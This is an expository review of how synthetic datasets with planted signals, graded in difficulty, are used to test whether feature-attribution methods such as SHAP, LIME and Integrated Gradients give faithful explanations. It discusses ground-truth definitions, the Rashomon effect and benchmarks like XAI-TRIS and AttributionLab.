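# Synthetic datasets of graded difficulty for testing the reliability of AI explanations

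## Why accuracy does not show that an explanation is right

Many machine-learning models are accurate but too complex for a person to follow step by step, so researchers have built methods to explain why a model gave a particular output. Most often the explanation is a feature attribution, which gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) an importance score. Lenders can use these scores to justify refusing a loan, and auditors can use them to look for bias, but both need the scores to be right. A model's accuracy, the share of cases it predicts correctly, does not guarantee that the scores are right, and on ordinary data there is usually no way to check them.

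A study of food security in Madagascar gives an example. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model to sort records into four levels of chronic malnutrition. They had 253 records from 23 regions, with 83 features such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. All three models had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.99 on the test set. With two classes, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; with four classes, one averages over the classes. The team then applied SHAP, a popular attribution method, to one of the models, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For some of XGBoost's predictions, SHAP gave all 83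 features zero importance.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence, which they say was so high that no feature mattered. That is hard to reconcile with how SHAP works. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP so that the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. If every score is zero, the output equals the average. But when the model assigns a region to the "Critical" class with near certainty, its output for that class is far above the average, because the class holds only a fifth of the records. The scores should then have a large total. Zeros would make sense if SHAP had explained the output for the smallest class, which probably varies little between regions. This is a guess, since Ralinirina and colleagues do not state which class's output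 they explained.

The study has other limits. That smallest class had three records, the test set had 45 cases, and two of the five cross-validation folds lacked at least one class. The fidelity scores are best ignored, because the formula gives a high value when removing the top features changes nothing, which is the opposite of the interpretation given in the text. The study shows only that an AUC above 0.99 and an empty explanation can occur together.

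### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

Explanations can also be rules, similar examples, or the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the narrower task of splitting one prediction into contributions from its features.

The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. It fails where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no importance, although x is the only input.

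Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input b that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the actual input x. A feature's score is that average times the feature's distance from its baseline value. With ∂ᵢf for the gradient with respect to feature i:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\,dt$$

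In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected output changes with each, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so most versions approximate the result, but TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, is exact and fast.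 Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the records and measures how much the model's error grows. It gives one score per feature for a whole dataset, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) stresses that the score holds only for the model being tested.

These methods can give different scores and all be correct. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so we can call an explanation wrong only after specifying the question it was meant to answer.

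### Faithful, stable and plausible

Suppose a bank's model computes its score from an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and ignores income itself. An explanation that ranks income as the most important feature would seem sensible to many loan officers. It is plausible, meaning convincing to people, but not faithful, because it does not match what the model computes. If the bank retrains the model with a different random seed, the new model may rely on income instead and predict just as well, because the two features are strongly correlated. A faithful explanation would then have to switch from the ratio to income. It would be right for both models but would lack stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input, training run or data changes slightly.

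The switch is realistic. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use the same pair of features and put their correlation in lending data at roughly 0.7 to 0.85. They write that over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank each feature first about half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. They also prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (that is, order every feature). If two equally good models use a pair of features in opposite orders, a complete ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. One can average over many retrained models, but this leaves the two features tied.

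A high stability score is easy to get, as the Madagascar audit illustrates. Ralinirina and colleagues added a little noise to each input and measured how much the explanation changed. Blank explanations made the calculation break down, so the team added a tiny constant to every score. Two blank explanations then counted as perfectly stable because they are identical, and SHAP on XGBoost came out as the most stable combination in the study, at 0.978 out of 1.

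Readers' impressions cannot replace a test of faithfulness either. In the user study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of varying correctness and then tried to predict an AI's decisions. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked their success only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among the people who predicted well. The ratings were therefore of little use when the explanations contained errors, which is when a warning would be useful.

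### Why real benchmarks cannot grade explanations

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the explanation highlights the grass. The attribution method may have failed, or the model may really rely on the grass. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations, points out that a person looking at the picture cannot tell which. The reverse case is worse, because an explanation that highlights the dog may reassure people about a model that in fact uses the grass. Checking either explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was meant to show.

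Sundararajan and colleagues found it inadequate to test an explanation by removing the highlighted pixels and seeing whether the model's score drops, because the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of a bad model, a bad attribution method and the altered data, so they used axioms to argue for Integrated Gradients.

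Another common approach is to have people mark the features that a correct explanation should identify, and to treat their marks as the ground truth. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a hate-speech benchmark whose annotators highlight the words that justify their labels. But a model can reach the same label using words that people would not highlight. The same problem arises with images. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly photograph in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. The network may well use the leaf as evidence, even though it lies outside any box a person would draw around the butterfly. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, accordingly classes comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility. It uses "fidelity", its word for faithfulness, only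 when the way the data was constructed determines the rationale.

Even perfect knowledge of the data would not be enough, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Researchers call the existence of many distinct, equally good models the Rashomon effect. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, illustrates it with 10,000 simulated credit scores from the formula

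Credit score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Each feature is independent of the others and spread evenly over a range: 0 to 50 for history, 0 to 10 for inquiries, 0 to 24 for delinquencies, and 0 to 1 for utilization. This makes the correct scores easy to work out by hand. In a linear formula with independent features, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and a feature spread evenly from 0 to b lies b/4 from its mean on average. The correct score for history is therefore 2.5 × 50/4 = 31.25. Li then trained five models, all with low error, and computed SHAP scores for each.

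| | Correct score | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

Li concludes that the data alone cannot determine which explanation is true. The table only weakly supports this strong claim. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, as the formula does. Only the support vector machine and the convolutional network change the order, and they swap only utilization and delinquencies, whose correct scores are almost equal. The largest error in any score is about 13%. However, we can tell this only because Li wrote the formula. With real credit records, the five models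 would give slightly different scores, and there would be no correct scores to compare them with.

On real data the differences can be much larger. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only test cases on which all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On census data about income, XGBoost's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find reason to investigate in logistic regression's explanation but not in XGBoost's, even though the two models made the same predictions.

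Some of this gap may come from the explainer. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling version of SHAP for the logistic regression, and Sarpong and Commey note that versions of SHAP can differ on correlated features because they treat missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana tried LIME on five of the datasets, the difference between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Still, the explainer seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found models with nearly identical performance that relied on different subsets of features, and the variation there came mainly from the random starting weights used in training.

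Equally accurate models do not always get different explanations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for 27 equally good models of wine quality from two model families. The dataset is simple and may contain little redundancy, which would leave the models few alternatives. Agreement among models also does not prove the explanations correct, because one method can make the same error on all of them.

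### What a graded synthetic dataset is for

The designer of a synthetic dataset first decides which features determine the label and then generates data to fit, so the ground truth exists before anyone trains a model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, does this by placing six kinds of geometric shape on crowded picture-book backgrounds. Every class uses the same backgrounds, so they carry no information about the label, and the paper counts any importance given to them as an error.

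Testing explanations on a synthetic dataset assumes that an accurate model has learned the intended rule. This assumption can be false, so designers have to distinguish the features that are statistically related to the label from the features that a particular model uses.

A single synthetic dataset also tests a method at only one level of difficulty, and success there may not carry over to a harder case. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no attribution method that was best in every regime of a controlled benchmark on tabular data. A synthetic dataset of graded difficulty is a series of datasets in which the designer gradually increases one property that makes correct explanation harder, such as the correlation between planted and irrelevant features. Researchers can then measure how far that property can increase, while the model still predicts well, before the explanation stops identifying the right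 features.

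## Building data whose correct explanation is known

Designers of synthetic datasets usually choose a label first, then plant a signal for it in a few features and hide the signal in noise. After that, they train a model on the data and compare the explanations of its predictions with the planted signal.

### Planting a signal, step by step

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built grey-scale images of 64 × 64 pixels, 40,000 for each version of their task. The signals are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces familiar from the game Tetris. In the simplest version, a coin flip decides each image's label. For label 0 the program draws a T-shaped piece near the top left corner, and for label 1 an L-shaped piece near the bottom right. It blurs the piece slightly so that the edges blend in, fills a second image with random noise, and adds the two:

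$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{signal} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{noise}$$

Here x is the finished image, "signal" is an image containing only the piece, and "noise" is the background. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between signal and noise. At α = 1 only the piece is left, and at α = 0 no model could do better than guessing.

The signal and the noise must start out equally strong for α to mean the same thing with every shape and background. Clark and colleagues therefore rescale them so that the squared pixel values, summed over the whole dataset, are the same for both. A piece covers only 256 of the 4,096 pixels, or one sixteenth, so each of its pixels is about four times as strong as the noise. At α = 0.2 the noise gets four times the weight of the signal, which makes the two about equal inside the piece if we ignore the blur.

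The signal term also determines what the model has to learn. In one version, the pieces appear at random positions and angles, so the model has to recognise the shape rather than rely on its location. Another version, called XOR, puts both pieces in every image and makes each one brighter or darker than the background. The label is 0 if both are brighter or both are darker, and 1 if they differ. The signal can also multiply the noise instead of adding to it, with x = (1 − α · signal) · noise, so that the piece only changes the strength of the noise.

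The noise term determines what might mislead an explanation. Clark and colleagues use three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together, and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. With smoothed noise, a pixel just outside the piece carries information about the noise just inside it, so a model can use that pixel to subtract the noise. The outside pixel is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that still improves the prediction.

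Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, control this effect more directly by splitting the noise into two parts:

$$x = \lambda_1\, a\, y + \lambda_2\, d\, z + \lambda_3\, \eta$$

The label y is −1 or 1, and a is the pattern of pixels that carries it. The distractor d is a second fixed pattern, whose strength z varies at random from image to image, and η is the remaining noise. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1. Wilming and colleagues keep λ₂ and λ₃ equal, so λ₁ alone determines how clearly the signal stands out.

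Clark and colleagues then use 90% of the images to train each model, 5% to choose which stage of training to keep, and 5% to test the result. They count a model as having learned the task if it classifies at least 80% of the test images correctly. This check is necessary because an explanation cannot be expected to mark the signal if the model never found it. Finally, they apply an attribution method and compare its scores with the planted pixels.

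### Tables, rendered scenes and altered photographs

In tables, both the noise and the signal can be columns of numbers. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that draws features from several kinds of distribution, including the multivariate normal, the many-feature version of the bell curve. In most of the paper's experiments, a single number ρ sets the correlation between every pair of features. A formula then turns the features into a label. The simplest formula is a weighted sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first feature has no effect on the label. Other formulas use steps or curves, or switch to a different set of weights when the features add up to a negative number.

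When the features follow a normal distribution, the designer knows the distribution of each feature given the others. If two standardised features have correlation ρ and the second has the value x₂, the first follows a normal distribution with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². Some versions of SHAP need these conditional distributions because they replace hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones. On real data they have to estimate the distributions, often from few similar records or none. With XAI-Bench one can calculate them. If there are few enough features to go through all the combinations, one can then obtain the correct Shapley values for a trained model, so the ground truth is a full set of scores instead of a list of features.

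The library can also imitate a real table. For a dataset on wine quality, Liu and colleagues measured the correlations among its 11 features, generated new records with the same correlations, and labelled each one according to the most similar real wines. The imitation keeps the correlations but gives every feature a bell-shaped distribution, whatever its real distribution was.

A copula, a mathematical tool for specifying how features vary together separately from how each one is distributed, avoids that restriction. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) use copulas to generate informative features, which enter the formula for the label. They then add redundant features, which are random weighted sums of the informative ones, and nuisance features, which are pure noise. A feature that scores lower than a nuisance feature may not belong in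 the model. In their simplest test, the label depended on x₁ and not on x₂. A logistic regression learned a coefficient of 11.98 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂, and the SHAP scores for x₁ were about a hundred times as large as those for x₂.

Those tables apply one formula to every record. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) instead divides a table's records into groups and labels each group by its own rule. The 12 available rules each use between one and ten of the 48 features. The dataset stores the relevant features with every record, so a tester can check each prediction's explanation against the rule that produced the record's label.

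Datasets can also use computer graphics to keep track of which parts of an image matter. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects with questions about them. The program that draws a scene also records which pixels belong to the objects each question is about. FunnyBirds is a set of artificial birds made of separate parts, so researchers can remove one part and see how the model's output changes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes one component of the FunnyBirds score as the correlation between these changes and the importance the explanation gave each part.

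Designers can also alter real images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses brain scans with artificial lesions, whose irregular outlines and varied anatomical surroundings are more realistic than Tetris pieces on noise. With such semi-synthetic data, the designer knows what was added to a photograph or scan but may not know what else in it is related to the label. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for tables, where less of the ground truth is known as the data become more realistic.

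### Two meanings of "correct"

Planting a signal determines which features are related to the label but not which features a model will use, and researchers disagree about which set an explanation should recover.

Wilming and colleagues take the first view. They allow a feature to count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. In symbols, with X_d for feature d and Y for the label, the set of features that an explanation may mark is

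$$\mathcal{F}^{+}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d : X_d \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent} \,\}$$

An explanation may mark only some of the features in this set, but none outside it. The set is a data-based ground truth because its definition refers only to the data, not to any model.

Their best argument is that people can misread an accurate explanation. Suppose that a physiological marker reveals a disease, that its normal level differs between men and women, and that the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker. An explanation that gives sex a high score then describes the model accurately, but a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Readers will likewise tend to assume that a highlighted brain region is related to the disease the model predicts.

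Other researchers ask only what the model uses, which is model-based ground truth. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) set a minimum requirement that, whatever "attribution" means, an explanation is bad if it highlights features the model ignores completely. The best reason for this view is that an explanation should describe a particular model, while the data-based set is the same for every model trained on the data. In the clinical example, a typing error in the patient's sex could change the diagnosis, and an explanation that gives sex no importance could not help anyone find the mistake.

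The two standards can also disagree about a feature that is related to the label but that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. To compute the SHAP scores for a record where both equal 1, we reveal the features in each order and average their contributions. If we reveal x₂ first, our best estimate of the output rises from 0 to 0.8, and revealing x₁ then adds 0.2. If we reveal x₁ first, the estimate rises to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. The scores are therefore 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, although the model doesn't use x₂. If we instead treat the features as independent whenever one is hidden, the scores are 1 and 0.

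Researchers call the first calculation observational and the second interventional. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, describe them as "true to the data" and "true to the model". They recommend the interventional calculation for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the observational one for studying how a drug response depends on RNA sequences. This seems right to me, since the loan applicant wants to understand the model's decision and the biologist wants to understand the drug response itself.

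Taken literally, the data-based definition also fails for the XOR version of the Tetris images. Each piece is bright in half of the images of each class, so no single pixel carries any information about the label. The definition would therefore count no pixel as important, although the two pieces together determine the label. Clark and colleagues mistakenly state that their ground truth matches the definition in this case, but the error is harmless because they also accept features that the designer has linked to the label "by construction".

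If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the dispute hardly matters in practice, because an accurate model gains nothing from using features other than the planted ones. Zhou and colleagues write that any reliance on a feature unrelated to the label hurts performance. That is true of their example, a white border added to randomly chosen images, but not of a suppressor. When the noise is correlated, the same score on a suppressor is wrong by one standard and right by the other, so a published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the designers chose.

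### When the model ignores what was planted

By the model-based standard, the planted features are the correct explanation only if the model uses them, and a trained model may not. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a very small example, a network trained on two images. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on two copies of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. It classified both edge-object images correctly but only one of the two central-object images, which is no better than guessing.

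An explanation that marked only the edge objects would have been faithful to this network, but it would have scored lower on a benchmark whose correct answer included both objects. The example used only one training image per class, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Even with a larger dataset, a network may use only part of a shape. A network with 99% accuracy on the images of *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* must be using the shapes, but it could tell squares from circles by their corners alone. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and choose scores that penalise missed pixels less than wrongly marked ones.

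The issue has a longer history in work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and a graph neural network classifies single nodes or whole graphs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the tests of GNNExplainer, the first explanation method designed specifically for these networks. The tests used random graphs with small planted patterns, called motifs, that determined the classes, and checked whether the method found the motifs. Tortorella (2025) still describes comparison with marked patterns as the typical way to evaluate graph explainers.

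Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected to comparing explanations with a ground-truth motif. As Chaszczewicz summarises their argument, the network may reach the right class without using the motif, and an explanation that marks the motif would then get full credit despite being wrong. A trivial explanation may also match the motif, and a weak network may not have learned the task well enough for the comparison to be meaningful. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the first two criticisms and notes that on some benchmarks even a randomly chosen node or link can recover the supposed ground truth.

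The house, a popular motif of five nodes that form a square with a triangle on top, illustrates the first criticism. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the house is not the most compact explanation, because finding the square or the triangle is enough to identify it. If a network relies only on the triangle, a perfectly faithful explanation will miss two of the five nodes.

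Faber and colleagues responded by building new benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* offers ShapeGGen, a generator meant to avoid the same pitfalls. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini and colleagues, 2025) adopted the model-based standard for scores on the links of a graph.

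### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues prove that a trained model uses a planted feature by corrupting the labels until the model cannot reach high accuracy without that feature.

Suppose we have photographs of two similar bird species, labelled 0 and 1. For each photograph we keep the label with probability r and flip it otherwise, without looking at the picture. How well can a model predict the new labels from the birds alone? For a given photograph, let p be the probability that its original label was 1. The probability that its new label is 1 is then

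$$q = r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)$$

As p goes from 0 to 1, q moves between 1 − r and r and never leaves that range. The best possible guess is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, and neither can exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. Since this holds for every photograph, it also holds for the expected accuracy on all of them:

$$\text{accuracy without the planted feature} \;\le\; \max(r,\,1-r)$$

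We change the labels first and then plant the feature, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph whose new label is 1. The watermark therefore predicts the new label perfectly. With r = 0.8, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, however well it recognizes the birds, so an expected accuracy above 80% proves that the model relies on the watermark. With r = 0.5, the birds give no information about the new label, and the limit is 50%.

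A real test set is finite, so a model might beat the limit by luck. Zhou and colleagues used 100 test photographs per species, or 200 for a pair. At r = 0.5, a model that ignores the watermark is in effect flipping a coin for each one. The chance that it gets at least k right is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ right}) = \sum_{n=k}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200}$$

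| Test accuracy | Correct out of 200 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110 | 9% |
| 60% | 120 | 0.3% |
| 65% | 130 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 95% | 190 | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

An accuracy of 60% would be convincing evidence that a single model wasn't guessing, but it is weaker evidence when many models are trained. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models in their first experiment, and if all of them had been guessing, there would have been about a 25% chance that at least one reached 60%. They analysed only models above 95%, which luck can't plausibly explain. Accuracy has to be measured on new photographs, because a large network can memorise random labels for the ones it was trained on.

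The method also works for other data, such as text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model that predicts these labels well must be using the articles.

The guarantee applies only to the altered region as a whole, so a model may use one letter of the watermark and ignore the rest. It also applies only to the test set as a whole, since a model that used the watermark on 90% of the photographs and guessed on the others would still be right 95% of the time.

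A more important limitation is that r = 0.5 removes all competition, whereas in a real hospital a watermark would compete with genuine signs of disease. Values of r between 0.5 and 1 restore some of that competition, but then the correct split of the credit is no longer fixed. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to find a range for it, treating the altered region and the rest of the image as two players and the model's accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 whenever the altered region is present, and at most r with the rest alone. The altered region adds 0.5 if it is added first and at least 1 − r if it is added second. The average is at least (1.5 − r)/2, and since the two players share a total gain of 0.5, the altered region's share is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable, so a test can catch only explanations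 that fall outside that range.

Dataset designers can also easily draw the correct region too small, because the absence of a mark can be evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could check only the top edge and call an image negative when it finds nothing there. A faithful explanation of that prediction would highlight an empty strip at the top, which would look like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore take as ground truth every place that any possible mark could have changed, whichever mark the image has. Clark and colleagues do the same in their simplest images, where the ground truth always includes the positions of both the T and the L.

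According to Zhou and colleagues, two earlier semi-synthetic datasets neglected these points. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those data and found that it did well given the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The background was sufficient but not necessary, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been correct. Even a background with the animal cut out contains information about the animal, because the hole has the animal's outline.

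Yang and Kim (2019) also combined objects with backgrounds. They expected an object to receive a high score if it was correlated with the label, even when the task was to classify the background. But the background predicted that label perfectly, so a model could have ignored the object. Zhou and colleagues concede that Yang and Kim tested whether their networks used the intended features. But the test images were unlike the training data, so accuracy might have dropped because the images were unfamiliar. In both datasets, only the region belonging to the class in question counted as correct, so an explanation that correctly pointed to something missing could have been marked wrong.

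### Building the model by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty about training by setting the network's weights themselves, so they know what it computes. The main task is to decide which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. The network recognises each colour, counts its pixels and compares the counts.

The recognition step shows how one can build a rule out of ordinary network parts. The following expression, in which ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero, equals 1 if a whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

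$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

To detect the number 5, the network computes two values, one that is 1 if x is greater than 4 and one that is 1 if x is greater than 5, with each being 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the second from the first. For x = 5 this gives 1 − 0 = 1, for x = 6 it gives 1 − 1 = 0, and for x = 4 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. A colour is a combination of three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the outputs of the three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three match. One of the finished networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which is comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

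Every pixel of a counted colour affects the output, and all pixels of the same colour affect it equally. Pixels of the chosen colour raise that colour's probability and pixels of rival colours lower it, so the ground truth also includes the direction of each effect. Ordinary planted data cannot supply this much detail about a trained model.

Zhang and colleagues counted a method as failing if its F₁ score was below 0.5. This score is high only if the method marks most of the relevant pixels and few irrelevant ones. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it. LIME scores patches of an image instead of single pixels, and whether it passed depended on the program that divided the image into patches.

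Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, the usual default, and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. The method can assign importance to a pixel only if the pixel differs from the baseline, and the dark grey background pixels differ from black.

The team could also give the network a deliberate weakness. In one version, colours outside the design make the output erratic, much as unfamiliar inputs can do to a trained network. The team used this version to examine a common way of judging explanations, which inserts pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks the output. The resulting ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking when the network lacked the weakness, but 0.02 when the weakness was present.

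AttributionLab's drawback is that its networks differ from the models people want explained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not fully behave like trained ones. The colour detectors, for example, each respond to one exact value and fall to zero one step away on a scale of 256, and training is unlikely to produce such narrow spikes. Some explanation methods may fail on these detectors but do better on the smoother functions of a trained network. The study also covers only image tasks and two older types of network, leaving out transformers, the type behind today's language models.

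The test is also one-sided by design. Failing it proves that a method is unfaithful for at least one network of the kind it is supposed to handle, while passing it shows only that the method is faithful for the network tested. Label reassignment, by contrast, works with an ordinary trained model, but it identifies only a region that the model must be using, not the importance of each pixel in it.

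## Raising the difficulty of explanation while accuracy stays high

A graded series of datasets can reveal a hidden failure only if the model keeps predicting well while its explanations get worse. If accuracy also falls, users already have a warning that something is wrong.

### Two kinds of difficulty

A dataset can be hard to predict, so that models often give the wrong label, or hard to explain, so that explanations often mark the wrong features. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) varied these two kinds of difficulty separately. In half of their 24 synthetic datasets, the label depended only on the first of two features. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, a small decision tree's accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%, but the first feature's share of the importance stayed at 97% or more. When they left the labels alone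 and raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 1, a random forest (a combination of many trees) stayed at 100% accuracy, but the second feature's share of the importance rose from 16% to 51%.

The forest's explanation gets worse only for a reader who wants to know which feature is in the rule. At a correlation of 1, the two features carry the same information. Forests normally let each split choose from a random subset of the features, so many of the trees probably use the second one, and a share of 51% may be correct by the model-based standard. Ayad and colleagues set the second feature's correct importance equal to its correlation with the first. If we scale their correct scores to add up to 1, the forest's error shrinks from 16 percentage points to 1 as the correlation rises.

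A claim of hidden failure therefore needs a stated ground truth, and also a stated tolerance. Let A(s) be the model's accuracy at step s of the series and E(s) the explanation's score against the ground truth. A failure at step s is hidden if

$$A(0)-A(s)\le \delta_A \quad\text{and}\quad E(0)-E(s)> \delta_E$$

Here δ_A is the largest loss of accuracy that a user would overlook, and δ_E is the largest loss of explanation quality that would do no harm. Designers should choose both before they see the results.

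The choice of E matters. For a master's thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) trained 100 copies of a language model to tell whether a text contained the name John or James. The texts were otherwise the same for both classes, and every copy reached 99 to 100% accuracy. The copies' explanations were less stable on longer texts, agreeing less on 50-word texts than on 10-word texts. But in the long text that Loncour examined closely, all the copies still gave the name the highest score and disagreed about the other words, whose scores were close to zero. A test that checked only the most important word would have found no failure in that text.

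### Properties that can be graded

| Property | How to make explanation harder | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Weaken the planted feature relative to the noise | Falls |
| Noise correlation | Let irrelevant features share noise with the planted ones | Holds or even rises, because the model can subtract noise |
| Redundancy | Add features that repeat the planted information | Changes little |
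| Shortcut strength | Make the shortcut match the label more often | Rises where the shortcut works, falls where it breaks |
| Interaction order | Make the label depend on combinations of more features | Falls |
| Number of features | Add irrelevant features | Falls slowly, faster if data are scarce |
| Sample size | Train on fewer records | Falls |
| Label noise | Flip some of the labels | Falls, at least as measured on flipped labels |
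| Shift | Make the test data differ from the training data | Falls on the changed data |

Noise correlation, redundancy and shortcut strength are the best candidates for causing explanation failures that accuracy doesn't reveal, because designers can increase them without necessarily making the label harder to predict. The other properties usually affect accuracy too, so designers have to compensate, for example by strengthening the signal as they add features.

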